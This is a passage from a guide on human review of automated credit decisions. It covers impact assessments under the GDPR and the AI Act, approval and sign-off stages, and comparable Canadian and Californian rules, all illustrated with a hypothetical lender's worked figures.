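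A small test can identify reviewers who catch almost no errors, but it cannot measure better reviewers precisely. If analysts catch 40% of wrong refusals, a test with 50 wrong refusals will usually show a rate between 26% and 54%. The lender would need about 6,000 test files, twice its monthly number of refusals, to tell whether analysts overturn 5% of correct refusals or the break-even 4.4%.

Another suggestion in the checklist is to test people's decisions without the system from time to time. The lender could then see whether its analysts or its model are better alone, which was the comparison that mattered most in the meta-analysis. If the analysts do worse than the model on every kind of file, they should probably spend their time checking facts and let the model weigh them.

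### Judging before seeing the score

An analyst who records a view before seeing the score can show that the view was their own and may make better decisions. The EDPS says that some clinics encourage radiologists to make an initial judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and that this can reduce automation bias.

This remedy makes sense if analysts follow the model too readily. The JRC's professionals had the opposite problem, and people who have already committed to an answer may be even less willing to accept good advice. The lender could try the method with half of its analysts and compare both halves' results on the test files.

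The method also takes time because the analyst has to read the whole file before knowing whether the case is close, so the EDPS suggests it for tasks that are not urgent. An hour's delay is usually acceptable for a loan application but not for a fraud alert on a payment in progress.

### Counting overrides

Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should define measures such as how often people override the system and how many errors they detect, and report them to management. An override rate is easy to calculate but can be misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or the system may have been accurate, and the same is true of the lender's analysts who never reversed a refusal.

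A high override rate does not prove that review is good either. In the loan example, the analysts reverse 255 of 3,000 refusals, or 8.5%, and more than half of those reversals are mistakes. The rate is informative when the lender combines it with the test results, or when it differs sharply between analysts. If one analyst reverses 20% of refusals and another with similar files reverses none, at least one of them is probably doing something wrong.

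The lender should also examine the reversals by group. The JRC found prejudice in its participants' choices, and the lender would detect similar prejudice only by comparing which applicants its analysts approve against the model's advice. EU Policy Lab's January 2025 summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

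The checklist also proposes auditing a fixed share of past decisions, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For the lender, a 10% audit would cover 1,000 files a month, about 700 of them approvals that analysts might not otherwise look at again. Such audits find patterns, but as the EDPS warns, they come after the decision has taken effect and do not help people whose files are not in the sample.

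### Limits on workload

Green told the *Financial Times* in February 2025 that overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The EDPS checklist includes measures against this pressure: a maximum workload per shift (set by each organisation), no other duties during review, and breaks after demanding decisions.

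The evidence for such limits is indirect. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure worsened automation bias, and the experiment with 2,784 participants found that people corrected fewer errors when correction took more effort. Analysts with 15 minutes per file will therefore probably catch more errors than analysts with five. But none of this research identifies the point at which more time stops helping, and the Polish case suggests that time helps little if a manager prohibits changes.

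A lender that cannot hire more people can make reversals as easy as confirmations by requiring one sentence of reasons for both. This would remove the incentive to confirm and take analysts a few seconds per file.

### Explanations, warnings and a second analyst

In the experiments, explaining the model's reasons to reviewers made no significant difference on average, though the Dutch affair shows what can happen when reviewers don't know those reasons. Wrong antidepressant recommendations did damage when a simple explanation accompanied them, and a fluent explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Berger and colleagues found explanations associated with better results mainly where people also learned whether the AI had been right, so a lender that shows reasons to its analysts should test them too.

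Training may also help reviewers catch errors. According to the EDPS, research has found that showing people a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. For example, an analyst who has seen the software miss a second income will at least know to look for one.

The software could also warn analysts when the model is unsure. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways to do this in consumer credit. The system can withhold an uncertain prediction, so the analyst decides alone, or show it with a yellow flag. They consider the flag legally safer in the UK. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little credit history, so withholding predictions would put members of those groups through a slower and more variable process. They leave open whether flags improve decisions, and note that people often struggle to interpret information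 about uncertainty.

A second analyst could reduce the number of harmful reversals. Under the EDPS checklist, decisions with legal effects or a high impact should have more than one independent reviewer. If the lender reversed a refusal only when two analysts separately agreed, and their mistakes were independent, they would correct 16% of the 300 wrong refusals, or 48, and overturn only 0.25% of the 2,700 correct ones, or about seven. Total errors would fall from 300 to about 259, whereas a single analyst raised them to 315.

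This need not double the work, because the second analyst needs to see only the 255 files that the first wants to reverse. The lender would have to mix in some other files, so that receiving a file does not reveal what the first analyst thought. Mistakes that both analysts share would make the real improvement smaller, as with the double check of biometric matches. The rule would leave 252 applicants wrongly refused, compared with 180 under a single analyst, so it suits a lender worried about bad loans better than a benefits office worried about claimants falling behind on rent.

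None of these remedies makes up for a bad model. The EDPS checklist advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the risks. If the lender's software cannot recognise a second employer, the lender would do better to fix it before launch than to ask five analysts to find the mistake 100 times a month.

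## Impact assessments before a system is used

If the lender had tested its software on applicants with two jobs before launch, it could have found the missed incomes without refusing anybody. To catch such problems in time, the GDPR requires a controller to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks to people, before it starts high-risk processing. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require some deployers of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). California and Canada have their own versions of these assessments.

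The DPIA replaced a system in which companies notified regulators of most processing and regulators checked risky processing in advance, as Rijo explains in *DPIA* (2026). Since May 2018, companies have assessed the risks themselves. They must consult the regulator beforehand only if a high risk remains.

### A human in the process does not remove the duty

Article 35(3) of the GDPR always requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in three situations. The first is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people "based on automated processing", if the controller uses it to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The other two are the large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and the large-scale monitoring of public places.

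Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on" automated processing, but Article 35 omits "solely". A lender whose analysts seriously examine every application may therefore fall outside Article 22 and still need a DPIA, because the analysts rely partly on the model's score. This difference makes sense because the DPIA should establish whether the analysts' involvement is meaningful, and a lender shouldn't be able to skip the assessment by asserting that it is.

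Other processing needs a DPIA if it is likely to create a high risk. The Article 29 Working Party listed nine criteria for judging this, such as scoring people, combining datasets, using new technology and keeping people from a service or contract. Processing that meets two of them usually needs a DPIA. A small lender that scores 100 applicants a month and can deny them a contract meets two criteria, even if its evaluation is not "extensive". A fraud flag that only sends a file to an investigator probably needs a DPIA too if the software combines several datasets to produce it, even though Article 22 doesn't normally cover such flags.

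Each national authority must also publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish a list of exemptions. The lists differ between countries, so a lender that operates in five countries has five lists to check. In September 2018 the EDPB issued 22 opinions on national drafts, asking some authorities to add items and others to remove them. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would replace the national lists with EU-wide ones.

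A company that skips a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is half the maximum for violating Article 22.

### What the lender has to write

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks.

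The lender's description should follow an application from the bank statements to the refusal letter. If it starts with the score, it will leave out the software that reads the bank statements and fails to detect the applicant's second employer.

To show that the processing is necessary, the lender has to compare it with alternatives. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft form, includes a field for evidence that the processing is effective and the least intrusive option. Suppose a model that reads bank statements identifies 80 of every 100 applicants who would later default, and a model that uses only income and payment history identifies 78. The lender would find it hard to justify reading every applicant's bank statements to identify two more of every 100 defaulters.

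The risks include those that arise when a system works as planned, which the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) separates from malfunctions and attacks. For example, a lending model may follow its design correctly and still refuse a reliable borrower because she has a short credit history. A DPIA written mainly by security staff could easily miss this kind of risk.

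The lender must state whether each measure is planned, partially implemented or implemented. Under the explainer, a measure counts as implemented only if it works in the live system and there is evidence that it does. Strictly, no review procedure for a new system can meet this standard before launch, but the lender can come close by running the model on current applications for a month while its staff continue to decide them as before.

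If the lender has a data protection officer, it must seek the officer's advice but need not follow it. The draft template has a field for how the organisation implemented the advice, which makes the advice harder to ignore without a reason. A vendor that runs the model on the lender's behalf must help with the assessment.

The lender must also seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". That phrase gives companies a lot of discretion, although under the template they have to explain why if they consult nobody. Consulting people needn't be expensive. The lender could spend an afternoon with debt advisers, one of whom might well mention clients with two employers.

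Finally, the lender must review the assessment at least when the risk changes. The template lists changes in the processing and in the organisation or society around it as reasons for a review. Retraining the model is an obvious reason, but a recession could also be one, because past payment behaviour may then predict repayment less well.

### A short DPIA for the loan system

Suppose the lender plans to let its model approve loans and have its five analysts review all 3,000 monthly refusals before they take effect. It tests the model on 2,000 past borrowers who repaid in full, 400 of them born abroad, and runs a one-month trial with analysts. All results in this example are hypothetical.

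| Risk | Cause | Severity | Measure | Remaining risk | Evidence that the measure works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful refusal** | The model underrates people with short credit histories | High: the applicant loses a loan they could repay | An analyst reviews each refusal before it takes effect | Medium | The model refused 160 of the 2,000 borrowers; analysts reversed 64 of those refusals |
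| **Indirect discrimination** | Postcode and other data stand in for ethnic origin | High: the same group keeps losing out | Remove postcode from the model | High | Refusals of good borrowers born abroad fell from 15% to 12%, but the rate for others is 7% |
| **Inaccurate data** | The software misses a second employer | High: the applicant looks poorer than they are | Show applicants their income figure and let them correct it before scoring | Low | In the trial, 92 of 100 applicants with two jobs ended up with the right figure |
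| **Token review** | Analysts have too little time, and reversing takes more work than confirming | High: nobody corrects the other errors | Allow 15 minutes per refusal, require a sentence of reasons either way, and plant test errors | Medium | Analysts took 13 minutes on average and found 41 of 50 planted errors |

The evidence for the first measure is useful but incomplete. Past borrowers are people the lender once accepted, so the test provides little evidence about the kinds of applicants it has always refused. The analysts also left 96 of the 160 wrong refusals in place, so almost 5% of all good borrowers were still refused. Others could reasonably dispute the "medium" rating for this risk. The lender should also consider wrongful approvals, because a DPIA covers the harm to a borrower who ends up with an unaffordable debt, but not the lender's own losses.

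Removing the postcode didn't solve the second problem. Other data can reveal much of what a postcode does, and a rule that looks neutral can still discriminate indirectly if it puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Another possible cause, described by Zuiderveen Borgesius, is the outcome a company tells its software to predict. If an employer defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, the software may disadvantage poorer people who live far from work. The lender may have made a similar mistake by training its model to predict late payments when what matters is whether borrowers repay. People with irregular wages might pay late more often but still repay everything.

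If the lender retrained the model to predict failure to repay, the rate for good borrowers born abroad might fall from 12% to 8%. With 400 people in that group, the remaining gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

A test by ethnic origin would be more direct than one by country of birth, but lenders normally don't hold data on ethnic origin. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows, but does not require, deployers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

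### Why an average can hide the worst risk

Companies often give each risk a number by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. If both are rated from one to four, a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can each score four. According to a footnote in the draft template, however, a very severe risk may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely.

Averaging the risks creates a similar problem. If the lender scores each remaining risk as one for low, two for medium and three for high, its four risks average two. The system then looks medium-risk overall, even though it refuses good borrowers born abroad much more often than other good borrowers.

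Law professor Alessandro Mantelero prepared *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a note for EU-funded researchers that is not official EU guidance. He had earlier proposed elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). According to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026), the note uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. A lender that follows this method and finds discrimination has to address it, because a good result on data accuracy cannot offset the discrimination.

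### When a high risk remains

As the table stands, the lender is not allowed to launch. It can improve the model, abandon the project, or consult the supervisory authority under Article 36 of the GDPR. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases. To allow for all 14 weeks and be ready by 1 June, the lender should send a complete request by 23 February. Even that may be too late, because the authority can suspend these periods while it waits for further information.

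In a consultation, the authority gives advice rather than a licence, but it can also use its ordinary powers, including the power to impose a ban. If it doesn't reply in time, the lender cannot treat the silence as approval, because under the GDPR's preamble the authority can still intervene later.

The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the lender must consult only if its own assessment shows a high remaining risk. It could avoid a delay of up to 14 weeks by changing "high" to "medium" in the table. The evidence column makes such a change easier to detect, because an authority that later reads "12%, against 7%" can ask how the lender concluded that the risk was medium.

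### If the refusals are solely automated

The lender's answer on human involvement affects most of the document. In the table, analysts review every refusal before it takes effect, so the lender needs staffing figures, logs and the results of tests with planted errors to prove that the review is meaningful.

A lender that lets a model refuse loan applicants on its own must use its data protection impact assessment to justify relying on an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. If it relies on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, it must explain why human review would not work. It must also plan safeguards for applicants and address the article's limits on using sensitive data.

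The remaining risk also changes if analysts review refusals only when applicants ask. Suppose one in five wrongly refused applicants asks, and analysts still reverse 40% of the wrong refusals they see. Of the 160 good borrowers wrongly refused in the test, 32 would ask for a review and about 13 would get their loans. The other 147 would remain wrongly refused, compared with 96 when analysts review every case. The lender would have trouble justifying a "medium" risk rating for both results.

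The lender would undermine both arguments if it claimed meaningful involvement and kept the contract exception as a fallback in case a court disagreed. If the DPIA shows that five analysts can review 3,000 refusals properly, an authority can quote it as evidence that automation was not necessary.

The lender would do better to decide in advance when it will stop issuing refusals. It might stop if analysts find fewer than 30 of 50 planted errors, or if refusals rise to 4,500 a month and leave analysts only 10 minutes for each. It can then hold refusals until it has more staff, rather than let them become solely automated decisions that no legal exception allows.

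### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act's requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers fewer organisations than its other rules on high-risk systems. The amended Article 27, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires a FRIA from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services, unless the system manages critical infrastructure. It also requires one from any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

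The lender therefore needs a FRIA for its credit model but not for its recruitment software, even though both are high-risk. A supermarket chain that ranks thousands of job applicants doesn't need one either. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the FRIA's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The lack of a FRIA requirement for these recruitment systems supports the criticism of its scope, though the supermarket will normally need a DPIA.

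A fundamental rights impact assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if any of those harms occur, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

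The lender cannot assess these risks without information from the provider. Under Article 13 of the Act, the provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures, and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Deployers must use this information in their DPIAs. If a provider reports only that its model is 87% accurate overall, the lender cannot tell how well it works for people with short credit histories, and should ask for that information before signing the contract.

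In similar cases, the lender may reuse an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) or rely on an assessment by the provider. It should be careful with the provider's assessment, because the provider doesn't know where the lender will set its threshold.

Much of the FRIA repeats the DPIA, and the 2026 amendment lets deployers copy or refer to the relevant parts. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two. It starts with a single description of the project and the AI system, then has separate sections on whether the organisation needs each assessment.

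However, the FRIA cannot replace the DPIA. Article 27's list does not require the deployer to assess whether it needs the system, and its item on measures covers what to do once harm occurs. The article also does not require the lender to wait for advice if the risk is high.

But one advantage of the FRIA is that the lender must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the AI Act, whereas a data protection authority may never see the DPIA. Public authorities, unlike private lenders, must also enter summaries of both assessments in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

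The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers the first use of a system, and the deployer must update it when any of its contents change. Affected people have no guaranteed role. *Proposing PaFRIA* notes that recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders but Article 27 does not require it, and the paper proposes a participatory procedure.

### Common forms, still in draft

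Companies may currently choose their own format for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published a draft template on 14 April 2026 and took comments until 9 June. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reported afterwards that the EDPB was reviewing the comments before adopting a final version. The EDPB says national authorities will then use it as their only template, or as a "meta-template" with which their own must be compatible.

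A common form would help a lender that operates in several countries, but it could also encourage people to fill it in mechanically. Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all* criticises the draft for dividing protective measures between two sections, because this may obscure which measure addresses which risk. The criticism seems justified, since a lender could describe its analysts' review as a measure that supports fairness, many pages before it assesses the risk of wrongful refusal.

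The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would go further. The EDPB would draft a common template and method, and the Commission would adopt them in a binding act, according to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*.

A standard form will be compulsory for the FRIA. The European Commission announced a draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to test the form on one of their own systems. Unlike a public consultation on its wording, testing could show whether people who fill in the form find risks they had not known about.

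### What the assessments are like in practice

Some organisations do the assessment late or not at all. England launched its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, NHS Test and Trace, in May 2020. That July, after a legal challenge from Open Rights Group, the government acknowledged that it had not completed a DPIA for the programme. The programme was urgent, but it collected health data and the names of people's contacts, so mistakes could have done serious harm.

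Some organizations complete the assessment but underestimate the risks. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and was still fined under Article 35 of the GDPR. The fine shows that authorities may examine an assessment's content and not just whether the document exists. Many low ratings don't prove that an assessment is wrong, since good measures should reduce risks.

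An assessment can also fail because it starts from a wrong legal assumption. In its 2020 judgment on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found both the force's DPIA and its equality checks deficient. The police had tried to address the right to private life, but the court found that they had not properly assessed the risks or the measures to address them, because the legal rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A lender could make a comparable mistake by wrongly assuming that its human review is meaningful, because the rest of its DPIA would depend on that assumption.

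Poor assessments may often come from a lack of knowledge. Based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations that develop, sell or use high-risk AI don't know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights. Interviews can show what people find difficult, but not what share of assessments is inadequate.

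The best-known success is probably a DPIA of Microsoft Office that the Dutch government published in 2018. It found that the software was sending Microsoft data about how employees used it, without adequate information or control. Microsoft changed the software and its contract with the government, and a 2019 follow-up concluded that this had dealt with the known high risks in the desktop version. A small lender would have much less influence over its vendor, but could use a published assessment in its own negotiations.

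These examples don't show how good a typical DPIA is. Fines and court cases overrepresent bad assessments, and the public seldom hears about a DPIA that made a company drop a harmful feature.

### Private self-assessment and its critics

Critics object that companies assess their own systems in documents that outsiders rarely see. The lender chooses which risks to consider, the scale for rating them and the evidence, and it profits if the project goes ahead. It may also start the DPIA after paying for the software, when finding the processing unnecessary would be expensive.

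Defenders can reply that the lender knows its system better than an authority does and can change it cheaply before launch. An authority that had to approve every system would either build up a long backlog or approve many systems without looking closely. A DPIA also creates a record that the authority can demand in a later audit. If the lender wrote in March that its software missed second incomes and launched it unchanged in June, it can't later claim that it didn't know about the problem.

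This reply justifies making companies write assessments better than it justifies keeping them private. The EDPB says that publication may be good practice, with exceptions for details such as security measures. A lender might reasonably worry that its staff would write early drafts less frankly if the public could read them, but it could still publish the final table. A debt adviser who read it would learn that applicants can correct their income before scoring, and a researcher could ask why good borrowers born abroad were refused more often.

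## Who approves the system at each stage of development

The lender's impact assessment found a high risk of discrimination against good borrowers born abroad. Someone at the company now has to stop the launch, but the GDPR does not specify who. Article 25, which requires data protection by design, does not mention stages, committees or signatures. It requires a controller to put suitable safeguards in place both when it decides how to process personal data and while it processes the data. The controller may take account of cost, available technology and the risk to people.

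The lender must be able to prove that it complies, because the GDPR puts that burden on the controller. Larger organisations usually do this through a privacy review, an internal process that examines how a system uses personal data during development. Each stage ends with a sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person that lets the project continue. If an authority asks in 2028 why the model uses bank statements, the lender can produce the comparison it made two years earlier and name the manager who accepted it.

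A data protection authority can fine a company for breaching Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection by design, even if a manager signed every approval form. The maximum fine is the same as for failing to carry out a required data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

From December 2027, Article 17 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for controlling the design, for testing before, during and after development, and for holding managers and staff accountable. Providers, including lenders that build their own models, will still choose the stages of development themselves. Regulated financial institutions can meet most of these requirements by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

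### Six stages for the loan system

The table shows one reasonable sequence for the lender's plan to have analysts review every refusal before it takes effect.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who advises | Who decides | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Idea** | Does the lender need a model, and may it use one? | Current error rates and waiting times; a first list of legal problems | Lawyers, privacy staff | Head of lending | A simpler method works as well, or the plan has no legal basis |
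| **Data** | Which data does the model need? | Source and accuracy of each item; results with and without bank statements | Privacy staff, lawyers | Head of lending | The lender cannot justify an item or correct errors in it |
| **Design** | Who can change a decision, and when? | Staffing calculation, screen designs, draft DPIA | Privacy staff, lawyers, DPO, analysts | Chief risk officer | Too few analysts for 3,000 refusals, and no exception under Article 22 |
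| **Testing** | Do the model and its reviewers work? | Error rates by group; a one-month trial with 50 planted errors | Privacy staff, DPO | Chief risk officer | Analysts find fewer than 30 errors, or one group does clearly worse |
| **Launch** | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Final DPIA, the DPO's written advice, sample letters to applicants | DPO, lawyers | Chief executive | A high risk remains and the lender has not consulted the authority |
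| **Material change** | Do the earlier approvals still hold? | The same tests on the old and new versions; updated DPIA | Privacy staff, DPO | Whoever approved the stage that the change affects | The new version fails a test that the old one passed |

The lender should decide at the design stage how humans will be involved, because this choice affects the software, the budget and the law that applies. If analysts have to record a view before they see the score, programmers have to hide the score until then. If the lender cannot afford enough analysts, it needs an exception under Article 22.

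The staffing calculation remains a guess until analysts have worked with the software. If the trial shows that a careful review takes 25 minutes instead of the planned 15, the 3,000 refusals would take 1,250 hours a month. That is more than eight analysts' work, and the lender has five. Before the launch, the lender can still hire people or postpone. If it discovered the problem a month after launch, it would be tempted to tell the five analysts to review faster.

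If a lender reviews the system at the idea stage, it can change the plan at almost no cost, but it can't know how often the model will refuse good borrowers born abroad because there is no model yet. After testing, the lender has those figures but has also paid for the software, so its managers will be reluctant to hear that they don't need it. A lender that can hold only two thorough reviews should probably hold one at design and one after testing.

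The head of lending can reasonably make the first two decisions, since little has been spent and someone has to start the project. Someone more senior should make the launch decision if the head of lending's bonus depends on the number of loans. In the earlier example, the launch would not be approved, because the model still refused 12% of good borrowers born abroad, compared with 7% of other good borrowers.

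The lender cannot repeat all this for every update, so it needs to decide in advance which changes are material. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has a useful list for federal departments. A department must reassess a system if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of people or uses it for another service. It does not have to reassess the system after security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works.

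The exception for retraining is sensible but hard to apply, because the lender doesn't know whether retraining has changed the model significantly until it tests the new version. The lender could run the same tests after each retraining, which takes little work once the tests exist, and start a full review only if the results differ.

### Who assesses and who answers for the result

Privacy staff do most of the work in a privacy review. They trace the data through the system, collect the evidence and rate the risks to applicants. They also need enough technical knowledge to notice when a project team has left something out.

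Lawyers advise on whether the plan is legal, for example whether the contract exception would cover automated refusals. Their advice is a poor substitute for an assessment of risks to people. A lawyer might correctly tell the lender that refused applicants seldom sue, but that doesn't show how many of them should have got a loan.

The DPO informs and advises the company, monitors whether it complies, and deals with the supervisory authority. Monitoring includes checking how the company assigns responsibilities and trains its staff. Under the GDPR, the company may not tell the DPO how to do this work or dismiss the DPO for doing it. The DPO also reports directly to the highest level of management, which helps when a head of department wants to keep a problem from the chief executive.

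Management decides whether to go ahead, and the company pays the fine if the decision was unlawful. In a small firm, one person may have to act as both lawyer and privacy specialist. Combining the data protection officer's job with the manager's is much harder to justify.

### The works council chairman in Dresden

The legal reason comes from the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC worked for a German company and chaired its works council, which represents the staff. In June 2015 he also became DPO for the company and several related firms. They dismissed him from that post in December 2017 at the request of the data protection authority in Thuringia, and repeated the dismissal as a precaution on the day the GDPR began to apply. The company argued that nobody could hold both posts without a conflict of interests. Two German courts sided with FC, and the Federal Labour Court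 then asked the CJEU what counts as such a conflict.

Under the GDPR, a DPO may have other duties as long as they don't create a conflict of interests. The court reasoned that the DPO must independently review the purposes and methods of the company's data processing, so the company cannot give the DPO tasks that would result in the DPO "determining the objectives and methods" of that processing. National courts must apply this test case by case, looking at the company's organisation and internal policies.

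The CJEU also accepted that a country may protect DPOs more strongly against dismissal than the GDPR does, as long as that protection does not keep someone in the post who can no longer act independently. The Federal Labour Court upheld FC's removal in June 2023, finding that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with being DPO.

The judgment concerned a second job and did not discuss sign-offs. A lender could argue that a DPO who approves or rejects someone else's plan determines nothing. That is plausible if the DPO only confirms that an assessment is complete, but much less so at launch. A DPO who rejects a model that reads bank statements and approves one that uses payment history has effectively chosen the method. If an applicant later complains about the use of payment history, the DPO has to investigate her own choice.

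It is safer for the data protection officer to write "I advise against launching until the refusal rates are closer" and for the chief executive to sign the decision. This also makes clear who is accountable for the decision.

Before the ruling, the Article 29 Working Party had already told companies that a DPO cannot hold a position in which they determine the purposes and means of processing, as Matheson's *Two Hats, Many Clashes* points out. In 2020 Belgium's authority fined a company €50,000 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit, roles that many people would consider close to a DPO's work. Norway's authority has followed the same reasoning in a case that ended in a fine of NOK 4 million, according to Mondaq's *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, but Not All*. The ruling does not bind British courts, but Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't ask your DPO to set their own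 homework and mark it* considers it relevant there because the UK's rules on DPOs are substantially the same.

### Canada: the higher the risk, the higher the approval

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out a more detailed approval process than the GDPR requires. It binds federal departments but not private lenders. It applies to software that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official make the final decision.

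The official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The level determines what else the department must do. In the 2023 version of the directive, the main differences were these:

| Impact level | Expert review before use | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
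| **I: little or none** | None | Software may decide | None |
| **II: moderate** | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| **III: high** | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| **IV: very high** | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The department must publish the experts' review or a summary of it before using the system. The experts may come from universities, other public bodies or a contractor, and for the lower levels they can be government employees.

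The directive requires a Canadian department whose software reaches Level III to put a person in charge of the final decision, however many cases there are. Article 22 leaves this question to the controller and the article's exceptions. But the directive's 2023 text does not set a minimum time per case, so the official could still confirm the software's recommendation without reading the file.

One set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a lower-level system, lists "None" for both the training required and the approval needed to operate. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II, and that departments record every time a human overrides the software. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government*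 lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the main improvements.

### How a score of 53% becomes 45%

Departments calculate a system's impact level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about protective measures, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for protective measures, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

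Suppose a benefits system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, which starts at 51%. If the department earns 62 points for protective measures, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 requirements, the department would then need neither a human to make the final decision nor the deputy head's approval, but it would need both if it had earned 61 points.

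The measures that lower the score might have little to do with whether claimants need a human involved in the decision, though rewarding good safeguards makes sense. A department could lower its score by consulting people and documenting its data, and then let the software refuse a disability benefit without human involvement.

Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for protective measures, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But it can understate risks, because a department that hasn't found out whether its data are biased may get a lower risk score than one that has.

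A second assessment should correct some of this. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know little, and again before using the system, to check that the answers describe what they built. They must publish the final version, so a researcher or journalist can question an unlikely answer. This is a significant advantage over a DPIA, which companies seldom publish.

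Canadian departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and they should consult their privacy office, which reviews the assessment before publication. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends that each department's chief data officer lead its work on AI, and calls for high-risk projects to involve privacy and security staff throughout.

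The weak point of this approval process is its lack of independence. The assistant deputy minister who wants the system is also responsible for assessing it, and even the deputy head works in the same department. Only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department. An expert reviewer can partly make up for this at Levels II and III, but the directive doesn't require the department to follow the expert's advice after consulting them.

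### California: names on the assessment

California's rules cover who makes the decision in more detail than the stages of development. A business must complete a risk assessment before using personal information in a way that poses a significant risk to consumers' privacy. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way.

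Under these rules, the property company that scores rental applications must state in its assessment whether it will go ahead with the processing. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) explains that the company must also list everyone who supplied information, apart from lawyers who gave legal advice, and record the names and positions of the people who reviewed or approved the assessment. At least one approver must have authority to take part in deciding whether the processing starts.

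This last requirement of the Californian rule prevents a common evasion, in which a junior privacy analyst signs the assessment and the head of leasing launches the software anyway. The analyst's signature is not an approval in that case. The rule makes it hard for the head of leasing to claim later that nobody mentioned the risk.

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance* describes the aim of the assessment as restricting or prohibiting processing if the privacy risk outweighs the benefits to consumers, the business and the public. But the business itself weighs the risk against the benefits, and it can count its own profits among them. A senior executive must certify the assessment, and the business must send the state's privacy agency a summary and an attestation that it has complied. The business must also review each assessment at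 least every three years, and sooner after a material change.

PYMNTS's *California's New CCPA Rules Bring Corporate Accountability to the Individual Level* (2025) describes this as a shift from corporate to personal responsibility. That seems overstated for most of the people named. An approver's name shows an investigator whom to question, but the name alone doesn't make that person liable for a biased model. The executive who submits the attestation is more exposed, since the rules require a declaration under penalty of perjury.

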